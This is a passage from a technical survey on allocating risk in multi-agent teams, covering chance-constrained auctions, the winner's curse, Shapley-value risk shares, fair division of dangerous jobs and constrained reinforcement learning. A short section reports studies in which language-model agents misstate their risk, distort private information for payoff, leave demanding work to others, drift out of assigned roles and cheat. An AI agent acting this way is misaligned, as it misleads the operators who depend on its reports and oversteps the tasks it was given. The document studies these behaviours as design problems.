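The team's promised score is the sum of the agents' promised scores, and the operator wants the chance of missing it to be ε. To find the risk allowance each agent should use in its own calculations, Ponda and colleagues assume that the agents' scores are independent and normally distributed, and that all agents get the same allowance, εₐ.

Let z(ε) be the number of standard deviations below the mean that a normal quantity falls with probability ε. For example, z(5%) is 1.645. If agent i's score has mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, it promises μᵢ − z(εₐ)σᵢ. The agents' promises add up to

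Σμᵢ − z(εₐ) Σσᵢ.

When independent scores are added, their variances add, so the team's total has a standard deviation of √(Σσᵢ²). The level that the total misses with probability ε is

Σμᵢ − z(ε) √(Σσᵢ²).

The two expressions are equal when

z(εₐ) = C z(ε), where C = √(Σσᵢ²) / Σσᵢ.

The means cancel, so only the spread of the scores matters. If one agent accounts for all the uncertainty, C is 1 and the agents use the team's limit. If n agents are identical, C is 1/√n.

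For six identical agents and a 5 percent team limit, C is 0.408 and z(εₐ) is 0.408 × 1.645, or 0.672. A normal quantity falls at least 0.672 standard deviations below its mean about 25 percent of the time, so each agent can plan with a 25 percent allowance. If each agent's score has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, each promises 86.6 and the team promises 519. The team's total has a mean of 600 and a standard deviation of 49, so its chance of falling below 519 is 5 percent. If each agent had planned at 5 percent instead, the team would have promised only 403, with about a 1 in 36,000 chance of falling short.

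Splitting a team failure limit works the opposite way, as the table shows. The last column uses the union bound.

| Number of identical agents | Each agent's allowance under a 5% shortfall limit | Each agent's budget under a 5% team failure limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 12.2% | 2.5% |
| 6 | 25.1% | 0.83% |
| 10 | 30.1% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 43.5% | 0.05% |

The difference arises because scores, unlike losses of agents, average out across the team. If one aircraft scores 20 points less than expected, another may offset it by scoring 20 more. But if one aircraft crashes, the safe return of the other five doesn't offset the loss, and each extra aircraft adds another chance of a crash. Using the shortfall formula to set exposure budgets would be a serious mistake, because six aircraft with a 25 percent chance each of being lost have an 82 percent chance of losing at least one.

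The larger allowance depends on the scores being independent. If the same headwind slowed all six aircraft so that their scores rose and fell together, the chance of missing the team's promise would be 25 percent instead of 5. Even a correlation of 0.3 between each pair of scores would raise that chance to 15 percent. A planner who knows the correlation can correct for it by using the actual standard deviation of the team's total in the numerator of C. At a correlation of 0.3, this reduces each agent's allowance from 25 to 14 percent.

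The normal distribution is also a poor fit for agents with only one or two all-or-nothing tasks. Suppose each of the six agents has a single task that scores 100 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. With a 25 percent allowance, each promises 100. The team then promises 600, which it will reach only if all six succeed. The chance of that is 26 percent, so the shortfall risk is 74 percent, although the formula was meant to hold it at 5 percent. This error is especially dangerous when an agent scores nothing because the task destroyed it.

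### Tests with six agents and sixty tasks

In the simulations by Ponda and colleagues, six aircraft shared 60 tasks, an average of ten each, and the team's total score was approximately normally distributed. Some aircraft were fast but unpredictable, and others were slower and steadier. Some tasks had high rewards but very uncertain durations, while others had lower rewards and durations that varied little. To reflect the mixed team, Ponda and colleagues set C in the formula to √(2/6), or 0.577. With a 5 percent limit on the team's risk, each agent's allowance is about 17 percent.

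At every level of permitted risk above zero, the new method guaranteed a higher score than either a planner that treated average speeds and durations as certain or one that planned for the worst case. The planner that used averages assigned too many tasks, so a single delay could make an aircraft miss valuable ones. The worst-case planner did well when the team could accept almost no risk, but was too cautious at higher limits. The agents' auction also matched a central planner that assigned tasks greedily with full information. When every agent used the team's risk limit as its own allowance, the team took much less risk than the operator allowed, which lowered its guaranteed score.

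Ponda's thesis repeats the test with other ways of setting the allowance. For identical agents, one alternative replaces the normal distribution with an exponential one that has a long tail of low scores. This suits urgent tasks, where an aircraft gets the full reward for arriving on time and can only lose points by being late. With a 5 percent team limit and six agents, the exponential version lowers each agent's allowance from 25 to 19 percent. It did slightly better than the normal version at higher limits and slightly worse at lower ones.

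The results differed more for mixed teams. The two rules that gave every agent the same allowance worked well. A third rule gave the fast, unpredictable aircraft a larger allowance than the steady ones, and the team's promised score was much lower. The unpredictable aircraft took on plans that varied too much, and the steady ones became too cautious.

A calculation with the normal model helps to explain this. Suppose three aircraft have standard deviations of 30 and three have 10. The third rule gives the first three allowances of 31 percent and the others 7 percent, while an equal allowance would be 23 percent for all. But the aircraft with larger standard deviations also contribute more to the team's uncertainty, because the formula for the team's standard deviation squares each agent's. If 30 and 10 are the standard deviations of the finished plans, the best allowances are about 18 percent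 for the first three and 38 percent for the others, so the third rule shifted the allowances in the wrong direction.

Allowances are hard to set in practice because the spreads depend on the agents' plans, and the agents need their allowances before they can plan. Ponda calls the best way to set unequal allowances an open question. Ponda, Johnson and How (2013) report in *Risk allocation strategies for distributed chance-constrained task allocation* that using knowledge of how agents' scores are distributed improved on the earlier rules.

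### Auctions for a shared resource

A team can also auction a resource that its members need for their tasks, such as power. *Multi-Unit Auctions for Allocating Chance-Constrained Resources* (Gautier, Lacerda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of robots on Mars that recharge from one solar panel. No robot knows exactly how much power it will need for the day's work. If every robot reserves enough for its worst day, most of the power goes unused, but if each reserves only enough for an average day, the team will often run short.

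In this auction, each robot submits several bids. A bid gives an amount of the resource, the average reward the robot could earn with it, and the chance that the robot would use more than that amount. The robot works out its bids from its own plans, which it keeps private. For each amount, it leaves out any plan if another has both a higher average reward and a lower chance of overuse.

The auctioneer accepts at most one bid from each robot and looks for the highest total reward. The amounts must add up to no more than the supply, L. If robot i's accepted bid has a chance εᵢ of overuse, and δ is the permitted chance that the team exceeds L, the bids must also satisfy

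(1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) … (1 − εₙ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Planners use this same product rule to split a team failure limit among independent agents, and taking logarithms again turns it into a sum. If every robot stays within its share, the team stays within L, so the rule keeps the team's chance of overuse at or below δ.

For example, two robots might share 10 units of power, with a 5 percent limit on the chance of an overrun. Each offers two plans that need 5 units. The cautious plan earns 6 points and has a 1 percent chance of overuse, while the bold plan earns 7 points and has a 3 percent chance. If both robots used their bold plans, the chance that at least one would overrun would be 5.9 percent, so the auctioneer accepts one bold plan and one cautious plan, which lowers the chance to 4.0 percent.

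Gautier and colleagues tested the auction on a grid that represents the surface of Mars. An ordinary move uses none of the resource but reaches the intended location only 40 percent of the time. A safe move uses one unit of the resource and works 95 percent of the time. The supply was enough for a quarter of all moves to be safe, and the permitted chance of exceeding it was 5 percent.

In the tests with two robots, a planner that only kept average use within the supply earned the most, but exceeded the supply in 25 to 50 percent of cases. Another method guaranteed the 5 percent limit by planning for at most a tenth of the real supply. The auction used about as much of the resource as the optimal plan. Finding the optimal plan took more than 500 seconds in every test with more than two robots, while the auction could handle larger teams because each robot did its own planning.

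The auction did worse in a test in which an advertiser divided a budget among up to 1,000 simulated customers. A version of the reduced-supply method that loosened its limit step by step earned more but took much longer. Gautier and colleagues attribute the auction's weaker result to the small number of bids it considered and to its use of fixed plans, which left some of the budget unspent. The product rule may also have contributed. Like scores, spending averages out across a large group, so one customer's overspending is usually offset by another's underspending. But the rule counts overspending by any single customer as a failure. With 1,000 customers and a 5 percent limit, it allows each customer only about a 0.005 percent chance of overspending.

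### Why the lowest risk estimate is usually too low

These auctions rely on agents knowing their own risks. When the estimates contain errors, choosing the agent with the lowest estimate tends to favor agents that have underestimated their risk, even if every agent reports honestly.

Suppose five robots each have a true 5 percent chance of failing at a job, and each estimates this chance with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The planner gives the job to the robot with the lowest estimate, which is about 3.8 percent on average. Over 100 such jobs, the planner would expect about 3.8 failures, but the actual number would average 5. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the winner of an ordinary auction is often the bidder who overestimated the prize the most.

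Winning estimates understate the risk more as the number of bidders grows. The average winning estimate is 4.4 percent with two robots and 3.1 percent with 20, although the job is equally dangerous in each case. A planner who adds up the winning estimates to check a team failure limit will therefore approve plans that exceed the limit.

Choosing the lowest estimate is still useful if the robots' true risks differ. Suppose those risks vary around 5 percent with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the errors are as before. With five robots, the winner's true risk averages 4.2 percent, compared with 5 percent for a robot picked at random, but its estimate averages only 3.4 percent. The planner can correct for this by moving each estimate part of the way towards the group's average. Here it should move them halfway, because the true differences and the errors are equally large, and this raises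 the winner's average estimate from 3.4 to 4.2 percent.

The auction by Ponda and colleagues has the same problem in reverse, since the highest bid wins. Each agent bases its bid on random samples, so the bid may be too high by chance. If the score has a standard deviation of 20 points, the typical error in its 25th percentile is 2.7 points with 100 samples and 0.27 points with 10,000. Ponda and colleagues let each agent choose how many samples to use according to its computing power. Agents with the least computing power would then have the noisiest bids and win too many tasks that they had overvalued.

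Estimates can also prove wrong during a task. A robot often meets unexpected conditions before it can confirm that it needs help. In simulated disaster missions, Rossano and colleagues used this delay to reposition robots that might be needed, which raised the expected value of the mission by up to 18 percent over methods that waited for confirmation.

### Misreporting, payments and track records

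Agents may also have reasons to misreport their risk. An agent paid for each job gains by understating its risk, and one that wants to avoid a dangerous job can overstate it. Both behaviours have parallels in language-model teams. Huang and colleagues describe agents that leave demanding work to others and choose easy tasks when resources are tight, and agents that distort information they alone hold to increase their own payoff.

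Gautier and colleagues propose a payment rule for robots with different owners. It starts from the price each winner would pay in a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, which is the value the other bidders lose because that winner takes part. A robot pays nothing if it stays within its share of the resource, and otherwise pays this price divided by the chance of overuse it reported.

Suppose the price is 2 and the robot's true chance of overuse is 4 percent. If it reports 4 percent, it pays 50 whenever it exceeds its share, or 2 on average. If it reports 1 percent, it pays 200 each time, or 8 on average, so understating the risk is expensive. Overstating the risk lowers the payment, and the auctioneer would have to catch this with statistical tests over many auctions. The rule also requires owners who can pay. At a reported chance of 0.1 percent, the charge is 1,000 times the ordinary price, which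 does little to deter an owner who would go bankrupt before paying it.

Another approach keeps a record of each agent's forecasts. *From Task Allocation to Risk Clearing* (Vassiliades, 2026) proposes a system called Risk-Aware Option Clearing for mixed teams of people, robots and software. Each participant lists the skills it can offer and forecasts how each would turn out. A central clearinghouse then assigns tasks by weighing expected benefit against risk, subject to deadlines and safety limits. In one example, a drone offers to survey a stairwell within six minutes. It reports a 90 percent chance of success, an 82 percent chance of finishing on time, and a warning about smoke. The clearinghouse might send it with a slower, safer ground robot as a backup.

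After each task, the clearinghouse compares the forecast with the result. It can then favour agents whose forecasts have been accurate and require larger safety margins from those that have been overconfident. In the simplest version, agents give no forecasts, and the clearinghouse estimates their risks from past results. Agents then cannot misreport a risk, but the clearinghouse has little data on a new agent or an unfamiliar job. Vassiliades has not yet run any experiments, and suggests comparing the system with ordinary auctions in a simulated disaster.

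When failures are rare, it takes many jobs for a track record to reveal that an agent misstates its risk. An agent that reports a 1 percent risk when the truth is 5 percent still has a 36 percent chance of completing 20 jobs without a failure. It takes 59 jobs to bring that chance below 5 percent, or about 600 if the true risk is 0.5 percent. The record also covers only the jobs that an agent wins. An agent that overstates its risk may never win one, so the clearinghouse would never find out that it was too cautious.

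Honest agents will also look overconfident because of the winner's curse. In the example with five robots, the jobs a robot wins have a true risk of 5 percent but an average estimate of 3.8 percent. The clearinghouse can't tell from this gap whether the robot understated the risk deliberately or by chance, but adding a safety margin of 1.2 points corrects the forecast in either case.

For agents that compete with one another, Vassiliades suggests rewarding accurate forecasts with a proper scoring rule, under which an agent gets its best average score by reporting what it believes. One such rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability of failure and the result, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Lower scores are better. An agent with a true 5 percent risk of failure has an average Brier score of 0.0475 if it reports 5 percent and 0.0491 if it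 reports 1 percent. The difference is only 0.0016, so the agent will still gain by understating its risk if winning a job is worth much more than a slightly better score.

### Agents that do not keep to their tasks

An allocation limits exposure only if the agents do the tasks they were given and no others. In the balanced plan for the six inspections, one robot has two 3 percent jobs and an exposure of 5.9 percent. If it repeats the 5 percent job after finishing its own, its exposure rises to 10.6 percent, well over a 7 percent cap.

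Huang and colleagues found that language-model agents can drift out of their assigned roles when the team shares its rewards and idle agents pay a penalty. An agent that has finished its own work then has a reason to take over someone else's. They also tested whether agents duplicate each other's work, by having one agent divide a market research report among three others and another model score the overlap. The agents coped well when the instructions were very clear or very vague, and did worst in between, where their attempts to adapt clashed with their assigned roles. The researchers ran each of the six versions only three times, so this is weak evidence about how often it happens.

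Agents can also follow their instructions too rigidly, which is dangerous if a task becomes riskier after the auction. Huang and colleagues gave a team of trading agents a mistaken strategy, such as never selling, and then showed them news that contradicted it. The agents' main goal was to protect the user's money, but they changed course early in only one of 12 runs. In another test, GPT-4o working alone always asked for clarification when a request was ambiguous, but when it worked as part of a team, the agents went ahead without asking in every run. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

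Vaid's experiments on cheating showed that telling agents to follow the rules may not be enough. Huang and colleagues also found that warnings often failed to stop harmful strategies that still benefited the agents, and they recommend building limits into the environment. For the inspection robots, these limits could be a lock on each area that opens only for the robot assigned to it, and a remote stop for when conditions change.

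## What cooperative game theory says about fair shares of risk

Markets and auctions can assign risks to agents without establishing whether the result is fair or what the owner of the robot that does the 5 percent job should get in return. Cooperative game theory treats the team's risk as a joint cost, like the fare for a shared taxi, and calculates each member's fair share.

### Putting a cost on every subgroup

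The calculation needs a risk value v(S) for every subgroup S and for the whole team. Under a team failure limit, the natural choice for v(S) is the chance that at least one member of S fails while doing its current tasks.

For example, agents A and B might share a power supply, so they always fail together with probability 10 percent. Agent C has its own supply and fails independently, also with probability 10 percent.

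| Subgroup | Chance of any failure |
|---|---|
| A, B or C alone | 10% |
| A and B | 10% |
| A and C, or B and C | 19% |
| All three | 19% |

The three separate risks add up to 30 percent, 11 points more than the team's risk. The agents have to divide this reduction, most of which comes from the overlap between A and B.

### The Shapley value

If the agents join the team one at a time, the risk each one adds depends on the order in which they join. The Shapley value sets each agent's share to the average risk it adds over all possible orders.

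| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| C, A, B | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Average | 4.83 | 4.83 | 9.33 |

The general formula for n agents groups together the orders in which the same agents join before agent i:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

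where the sum runs over every subgroup S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of agents in S.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only rule with four properties, which *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* (2016) lists:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the cost of the whole team.
- Symmetry: two agents that add the same cost to every subgroup pay the same.
- Dummy player: an agent that adds nothing to any subgroup pays nothing.
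- Linearity: if a cost is the sum of two others, each agent's share of it is the sum of its shares of those two.

Linearity makes it easier to divide the chance that at least one agent fails, because we can treat each possible outcome separately. In an outcome where k agents fail, a subgroup has a value of 1 if it contains any of them and 0 if it doesn't. The failed agents each get a share of 1/k by symmetry, and the others get zero because they are dummies. An agent's Shapley share is therefore the average of 1/k over all missions, counting zero for the missions in which it survives.

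In the example, only A and B fail in 9 percent of missions, only C fails in another 9 percent, and all three fail in 1 percent. A's share is 9/2 + 1/3 = 4.83, and C's is 9 + 1/3 = 9.33. The team could collect the charges after each failed mission. If each failure costs 1,000 credits and the agents that failed split the bill equally, A will pay an average of 48.3 credits per mission.

When failures are independent and rare, the shares are close to the agents' own exposures. The inspection robots with exposures of 6.9, 6.9 and 4.0 percent have shares of 6.5, 6.5 and 3.7 percent, which add up to the team's risk of 16.7 percent. These figures assume that a subgroup is responsible only for its own jobs. If any subgroup would have to do all six inspections itself, every subgroup has a risk of 16.7 percent and each robot's share is 5.6 percent. The first assumption suits robots whose owners each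 brought their own jobs, and the second suits a team that took on the contract jointly.

Finance has the same difficulty. Some formulas in the bank capital rules that *RiskTrace* (2026) examines produce no value for certain subgroups, so an analyst has to specify a cost for those subgroups before calculating any shares.

### Shares that no subgroup would reject

A set of charges is in the core if it covers the team's whole cost and no subgroup pays more than it would alone. The Shapley shares in the example pass this test. Each agent pays less than the 10 it would pay alone. A and B together pay 9.67, compared with 10 if they formed their own team. A and C together pay 14.17, compared with 19, and the same is true of B and C.

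The core usually contains many other sets of charges. Here, C's charge can be anything from 9 to 10, and A and B can divide the rest however they like. B's charge could be zero, since A and C would be no better off without B. The core prevents a subgroup from being overcharged, but it doesn't require equal charges for equal agents.

The core can also apply to robots that can't leave their team, because it requires every group to bear at least the risk that it adds to everyone else. *On the Impossibility of Fair Risk Allocation* (Csóka and Pintér, 2015) gives this reading when it considers whether the core is relevant to the divisions of a firm, which can't leave either. C's lower limit of 9 is the increase from 10 to 19 percent when C joins A and B, so if C bore less, A and B would bear some of the risk that C adds.

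Simpler rules can fail the test. *Sharpening Shapley Allocation* (Scaringi and Bianchetti, 2025) reviews the rules that banks use. One divides the total risk in proportion to each unit's own risk, and another in proportion to the risk each unit would add if it joined last. The paper also covers the nucleolus, which makes the least satisfied subgroup as well off as possible compared with acting alone.

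| Rule | A | B | C | In the core? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to own risk | 6.33 | 6.33 | 6.33 | No: A and B pay 12.67, against 10 alone |
| Proportional to risk added last | 0 | 0 | 19 | No: C pays 19, against 10 alone |
| Shapley value | 4.83 | 4.83 | 9.33 | Yes |
| Nucleolus | 4.75 | 4.75 | 9.50 | Yes |

Dividing risk in proportion to each agent's exposure does not account for the overlap between A and B, although it looks fair. If each agent's share is instead the risk it adds by joining last, A and B get no share, because each adds nothing once the other is there.

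For the chance of any failure, the core is never empty. When agent i joins a group S, it adds

v(S with i) − v(S) = P(i fails and nobody in S fails).

This probability can only stay the same or shrink as S grows. Suppose the agents join in some order and each agent's share is the risk it adds. In any subgroup, each member joins after the subgroup's earlier members and perhaps some outsiders, so its share is no more than the risk it would have added if only the subgroup were joining. The subgroup's total share is therefore at most the risk it would have alone. This holds for every order, so it also holds for the average over all orders, which is the Shapley value. The argument doesn't depend on how the failures are related. Cost functions with this shrinking property are called submodular, and *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* gives the general result that their Shapley value lies in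 the core.

Other definitions of cost can leave the core empty. If cost is the chance of losing two or more agents at once, any single agent has a cost of zero, because one agent can't account for two losses. The whole team has a cost of 10 percent, from the missions in which A and B fail together. At least one agent must be charged more than its stand-alone cost of zero, so the core is empty. The Shapley shares still exist, at 4.83 for A, 4.83 for B and 0.33 for C. C's charge drops from 9.33 to 0.33, although its tasks and exposure are the same.

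The choice of cost also affects what agents gain by changing their behaviour. If C switches to the shared power supply and always fails with A and B, its charge for the chance of any failure falls from 9.33 to 3.33, but the team loses all three agents in 10 percent of missions instead of 1 percent. Charging for multiple losses would discourage the switch, because C's charge would rise from 0.33 to 3.33.

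### Denault's conditions for dividing risk capital

A bank holds risk capital, which is money set aside against losses, and has to divide this requirement among its divisions. The requirement for the whole bank is usually smaller than the sum of what the divisions would need separately, because their losses partly offset one another. Denault (2001), in *Coherent allocation of risk capital*, calls an allocation coherent if it distributes the full amount and meets three conditions:

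- No undercut: no group of divisions pays more than it would need alone, which is the core condition.
- Symmetry: divisions that add the same risk to every group pay the same.
- Riskless allocation: a division that holds only cash gets a credit for exactly that amount.

The cash condition has no exact equivalent for chances of failure. The closest is the dummy property, under which an agent that can't fail gets no share of the risk.

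Denault's main result supports a variant called the Aumann–Shapley value, which lets units take part fractionally. This method increases every unit's activity together, from zero to full size, and assigns each unit the risk that its own growth adds along the way. For robots with independent failures, this makes the shares proportional to the logarithmic weights of their jobs. The three inspection robots' shares match their ordinary Shapley shares to within 0.01 points. The 5 percent job has 28 percent of the total weight, so it adds 4.7 points to the share of whichever robot does it.

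These conditions can conflict with good incentives. Csóka and Pintér add a condition called strong monotonicity, which requires that a division's charge not rise if the division lowers the risk it adds to every group. They prove that no rule can guarantee both strong monotonicity and an allocation in the core for all coherent measures of risk, a class that includes CVaR. In their example, division 2 can secure a gain of 1 by working with either division 1 or division 3, while 1 and 3 gain nothing without it. The Shapley value gives 2/3 to division 2 and 1/6 to each of the others. Divisions 1 and 2 together receive 5/6, although they could secure 1 on their own. The only allocation in the core gives the whole gain to division 2.

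When risk is measured as the chance of any failure, the Shapley value has both properties, so they don't conflict. A planner who assigns agents shares of the risk under a CVaR limit may have to give up one of the properties.

### A charge does not change the danger

A pays 4.83 but still fails in 10 percent of missions. If its exposure budget is 7 percent, the low charge does not bring it within budget. The Shapley value divides the cost of a plan that already exists, so A does the same tasks before and after the calculation.

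In *Designing entry-monotone risk-sharing pools*, Blier-Wong and Lauzier (2026) separate two decisions for groups such as insurers and governments. The members first decide who will bear which uncertain losses, and then who will pay whom to make that arrangement acceptable. Fixed payments that sum to zero across the group change how the benefit is divided but not who bears the uncertain losses.

A contract can transfer the losses themselves in an insurance pool, because they are sums of money, but it can transfer only the financial part of a robot's loss. If an insurer agrees to replace robot A, that protects A's owner financially, but A is just as likely to be destroyed. Reducing A's exposure requires giving it different tasks or making its tasks safer. The difference matters most when the agents are people, because compensation doesn't undo an injury.

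### Fair ways to divide the danger itself

A planner who wants to distribute exposure to risk fairly must therefore compare task assignments. Several reasonable rules for comparing them give different results even in a small case.

For example, two robots might share four jobs in a radiation area. One has shielding, so it receives a smaller dose on every job. It can also absorb 20 units before its electronics become unreliable, while the unshielded robot can absorb 10.

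| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 | Job 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose to the shielded robot | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Dose to the unshielded robot | 5 | 9 | 5 | 4 |

There are 16 possible assignments, and five rules each choose a different one.

| Rule | Shielded robot's jobs | Its dose | Unshielded robot's dose | Total dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total dose | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Equal doses | 1, 3, 4 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
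| Smallest maximum dose | 1, 2, 4 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Equal use of capacity | 1, 2, 3 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| No robot would be safer with the other's list | 1, 2 | 4 | 9 | 13 |

Equal doses are the hardest to defend, because both robots receive 9 units when another assignment would give them 7 and 5. The equal plan balances the doses by giving the unshielded robot the job it is least suited to. The min-max assignment, which makes the larger dose as small as possible, avoids this waste.

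The capacity rule measures each robot's dose as a share of what it can withstand, and here both robots use 40 percent of their capacity. This is often the most useful comparison for machines, because a dose of 7 units does much less harm to a robot that can absorb 20 than to one that can absorb 10. The rule is more troubling for people, because it exposes those who are better able to survive danger to more of it.

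The last rule comes from the study of fair division, where economists and computer scientists call unwanted tasks chores. An assignment is envy-free if no agent would prefer another's list to its own, judging both by the doses it would receive itself. The shielded robot would receive 11 units from all four jobs, so it must receive no more than 5.5 to avoid envy. Under the smallest-maximum plan it receives 7, but would receive only 4 from the other robot's list. The envy-free plan therefore protects the shielded robot from doing extra work just because it is good at it, but raises the unshielded robot's dose from 5 to 9 units.

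Often no envy-free assignment exists. If two identical robots have a single dangerous job between them, the one that gets it will envy the other's empty list. A weaker condition allows envy if it would vanish when the envious agent dropped one task from its own list. Agents can always meet this condition if each agent's total exposure is the sum of its exposures from individual tasks. They take turns choosing the remaining task they mind least until all are assigned. The smallest-maximum plan in the table also meets the condition, because without job 4 the shielded robot would receive 4 units from its own list, the same as it would from the other robot's.

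A lottery is another way to divide the risk of a single job. If a coin toss decides which robot does the 5 percent job, each has a 2.5 percent risk before the toss, but afterwards one has 5 percent and the other has none. A cap on each robot's risk would allow this if it applied before the toss, but might not if it applied afterwards. Payment can also remove envy, by making a robot's owner indifferent between having the robot do the job for a fee and paying the fee to avoid it.

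### Why a self-interested agent would take a dangerous job

An agent that can refuse a dangerous job will take it only if joining the arrangement leaves it at least as well off as staying out. Economists call this condition individual rationality. If one operator owns all the robots, the condition doesn't matter and any payments are just bookkeeping.

How risk is shared matters a great deal when the robots have separate owners. Suppose one owner has a contract for a job with a 5 percent risk of losing its robot, which is worth 10,000 credits. The average loss is 500 credits. Another owner has an equally reliable robot worth 4,000 credits, so its average loss would be 200. Sending the cheaper robot saves 300 credits on average, and both owners gain if the first pays the second between 200 and 500. The Shapley value splits the saving equally, with a payment of 350.

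Covering the average loss may not be enough if the owners dislike uncertainty. Blier-Wong and Lauzier give an example in which two agents each face a loss of 1 with probability one half, and always lose at the same time. One agent would pay up to 0.75 to be rid of its loss, and the more cautious one would pay up to 0.875. The cheapest arrangement is for the less cautious agent to take both losses. This adds 0.5 to its average loss, but because the losses always coincide, taking both doubles its risk, and the second loss costs it another 0.75. A payment of 0.5 would leave it worse off, so the two can agree only on a payment between 0.75 and 0.875.

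The result changes if exactly one of the two agents loses each time. The combined loss is then always 1, so an agent that takes on both losses faces no uncertainty, and a payment of 0.5 for doing so leaves both agents better off. An agent that accepts dangerous work on top of its own should therefore ask for more if losses from the new work tend to happen at the same time as losses from its own.

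Payments that satisfy each agent individually may still leave a subgroup that could do better by making its own arrangement. Blier-Wong and Lauzier prove that a pool of risk-averse members can always find payments that no subgroup would reject. The result applies only to losses that members can value in money and transfer to one another. They intend it for institutions and consider it less suitable for households, whose attitude to a loss can depend on how much money they have left. It does not show that payment can make it acceptable to send a particular person into danger.

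### Whether newcomers make existing members worse off

Suppose the team starts with only A and B. Their risk is 10 percent, and each agent's share is 5 percentage points. When C joins, the team's risk rises to 19 percent. Under the Shapley value, A's share falls from 5 points to 4.83. If the agents divide the team's risk in proportion to their own risks, A's share rises from 5 points to 6.33, even though A's tasks have not changed.

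Blier-Wong and Lauzier call a rule entry-monotone if no existing member loses when someone joins. They prove that a proportional rule has this property only if the cost per unit of weight never rises as the pool grows. In the example, the weights are the agents' own equal risks, and the cost per agent rises from 5 to 6.33.

When the shared risk is the chance that at least one agent fails, the Shapley value is always entry-monotone. The agents that fail in a mission divide the charge equally, and a newcomer can only increase the number of agents that share it. This agrees with a more general result, which Blier-Wong and Lauzier cite from earlier work, that the Shapley value never harms existing members if an agent's contribution to the group's savings never falls as the group grows.

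They warn that risk-sharing pools rarely meet this condition. In one of their examples, two members save 1/2 by pooling their losses, and the Shapley value gives each of them 1/4. Then a third member joins, with losses identical to the first member's. The group's total saving remains 1/2, but the first member's share falls to 1/12 because the newcomer can take its place. The second member's share rises to 1/3 because both others need it.

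A newcomer can lower the existing members' charges and still push the team over its risk limit. If A and B work under a 15 percent limit on team failure, adding C raises the team's risk to 19 percent. If three agents instead split a 10 percent limit equally, adding a fourth cuts each agent's budget from 3.33 to 2.5 percent, so the original three would be allowed less risk even though they would be charged less for it.

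A newcomer reduces the others' exposure only by taking over some of their tasks. With a fourth inspection robot, for example, the tasks can be divided into lists of 5, 4+1, 3+2 and 3, which lowers the highest exposure from 5.95 to 5 percent.

### Calculating the shares for a large team

The exact Shapley formula soon becomes impractical because the number of subgroups doubles with each extra agent. Scaringi and Bianchetti count n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ steps for n agents, each of which requires knowing the risk of a subgroup. That is about 10 million steps for 20 agents and 28 quadrillion for 50.

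The usual remedy is to sample the orders in which agents could join and average the results. The computation then grows only in proportion to the number of agents. Scaringi and Bianchetti tested this on bank portfolios and concluded that it makes the Shapley value practical for tens of business units. They recommend using the exact formula for small groups and sampling for larger ones.

Small shares are harder to estimate than large ones. In *Portfolio risk allocation through Shapley value*, Hagan, Lesniewski and colleagues (2021) ran 100,000 simulations to divide the variance of a total among 25 sources of risk, then compared the estimates with an exact formula. The estimate for the largest share was 2 percent too low (4,227 instead of 4,307), but the estimate for a small one was more than a third too high (198 instead of 145). An agent with a small share could reasonably object to an error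 that large.

Some costs can be divided by shortcuts that don't require calculating the cost for any subgroup. If the cost is the chance that any agent fails, a planner can simulate whole missions and divide each failed mission equally among the agents that failed in it. If the cost is variance, Hagan and colleagues used an exact formula in which each agent's share is the covariance between its own result and the team's total. This formula suits teams with a shortfall limit, where the spread of the total score matters. If the agents are independent, each agent's share is its own variance. For example, if three aircraft in a team of six have scores with a standard deviation of 30 and the other three have 10, each of the first three accounts for 30 percent of the variance and each of the others for 3.3 percent. These shortcuts are especially useful when a training program has to divide a safety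 cost among learning agents many thousands of times.

A share can also be negative if an agent lowers the risk of the groups it joins. This can't happen when the cost is the chance of any failure, but it can when the cost is the chance of leaving a job undone. With no robots, the most dangerous inspection is certain to be left undone. With one robot the chance is 5 percent, and with two independent robots it is 0.25 percent. Each robot's Shapley share is then about −49.9 percentage points, a credit for making the inspection possible. As *RiskTrace* points out, the Shapley value divides only the difference in cost between the full team and an empty one. The original 100 points should be counted separately, perhaps against the customer who wants the inspection.

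Banks often want every share to be positive. Scaringi and Bianchetti offer two ways to do this. One sets negative shares to zero, the other removes their minus signs, and both then rescale the shares so that they still add up to the total. Neither is suitable for a team that relies on backups. Setting negative shares to zero takes away a backup robot's credit for reducing the risk, and removing the minus signs would give the robot a larger share of the risk the more it reduced the total.

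## Training a team on one shared safety cost

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to more reward. Its policy is the rule it has learned for choosing actions, and an episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish.

A team that learns this way also needs a signal for danger. In a constrained Markov game, the environment is in some state at each step, every agent chooses an action, and the state and actions together determine the reward, the cost and the chances of each possible next state. The cost might be one unit whenever a robot hits something. In the version that Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, set out, the whole team shares one reward r, one cost c and one budget d for each episode. The team's problem is to

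maximise J_R = E[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ]

subject to J_C = E[Σₜ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d,

where E stands for the average over episodes and γ is a discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that can give later steps less weight.

The usual method turns the limit into a penalty with a Lagrange multiplier, λ. The agents learn to increase J_R − λ(J_C − d), and after each round of training the program updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)),

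where η sets the size of the step. Say the budget is 0.10 and η is 5. If the team's average cost is 0.30, λ rises by 1 and the agents have more reason to be careful. If the cost then drops to 0.06, λ falls by 0.2.

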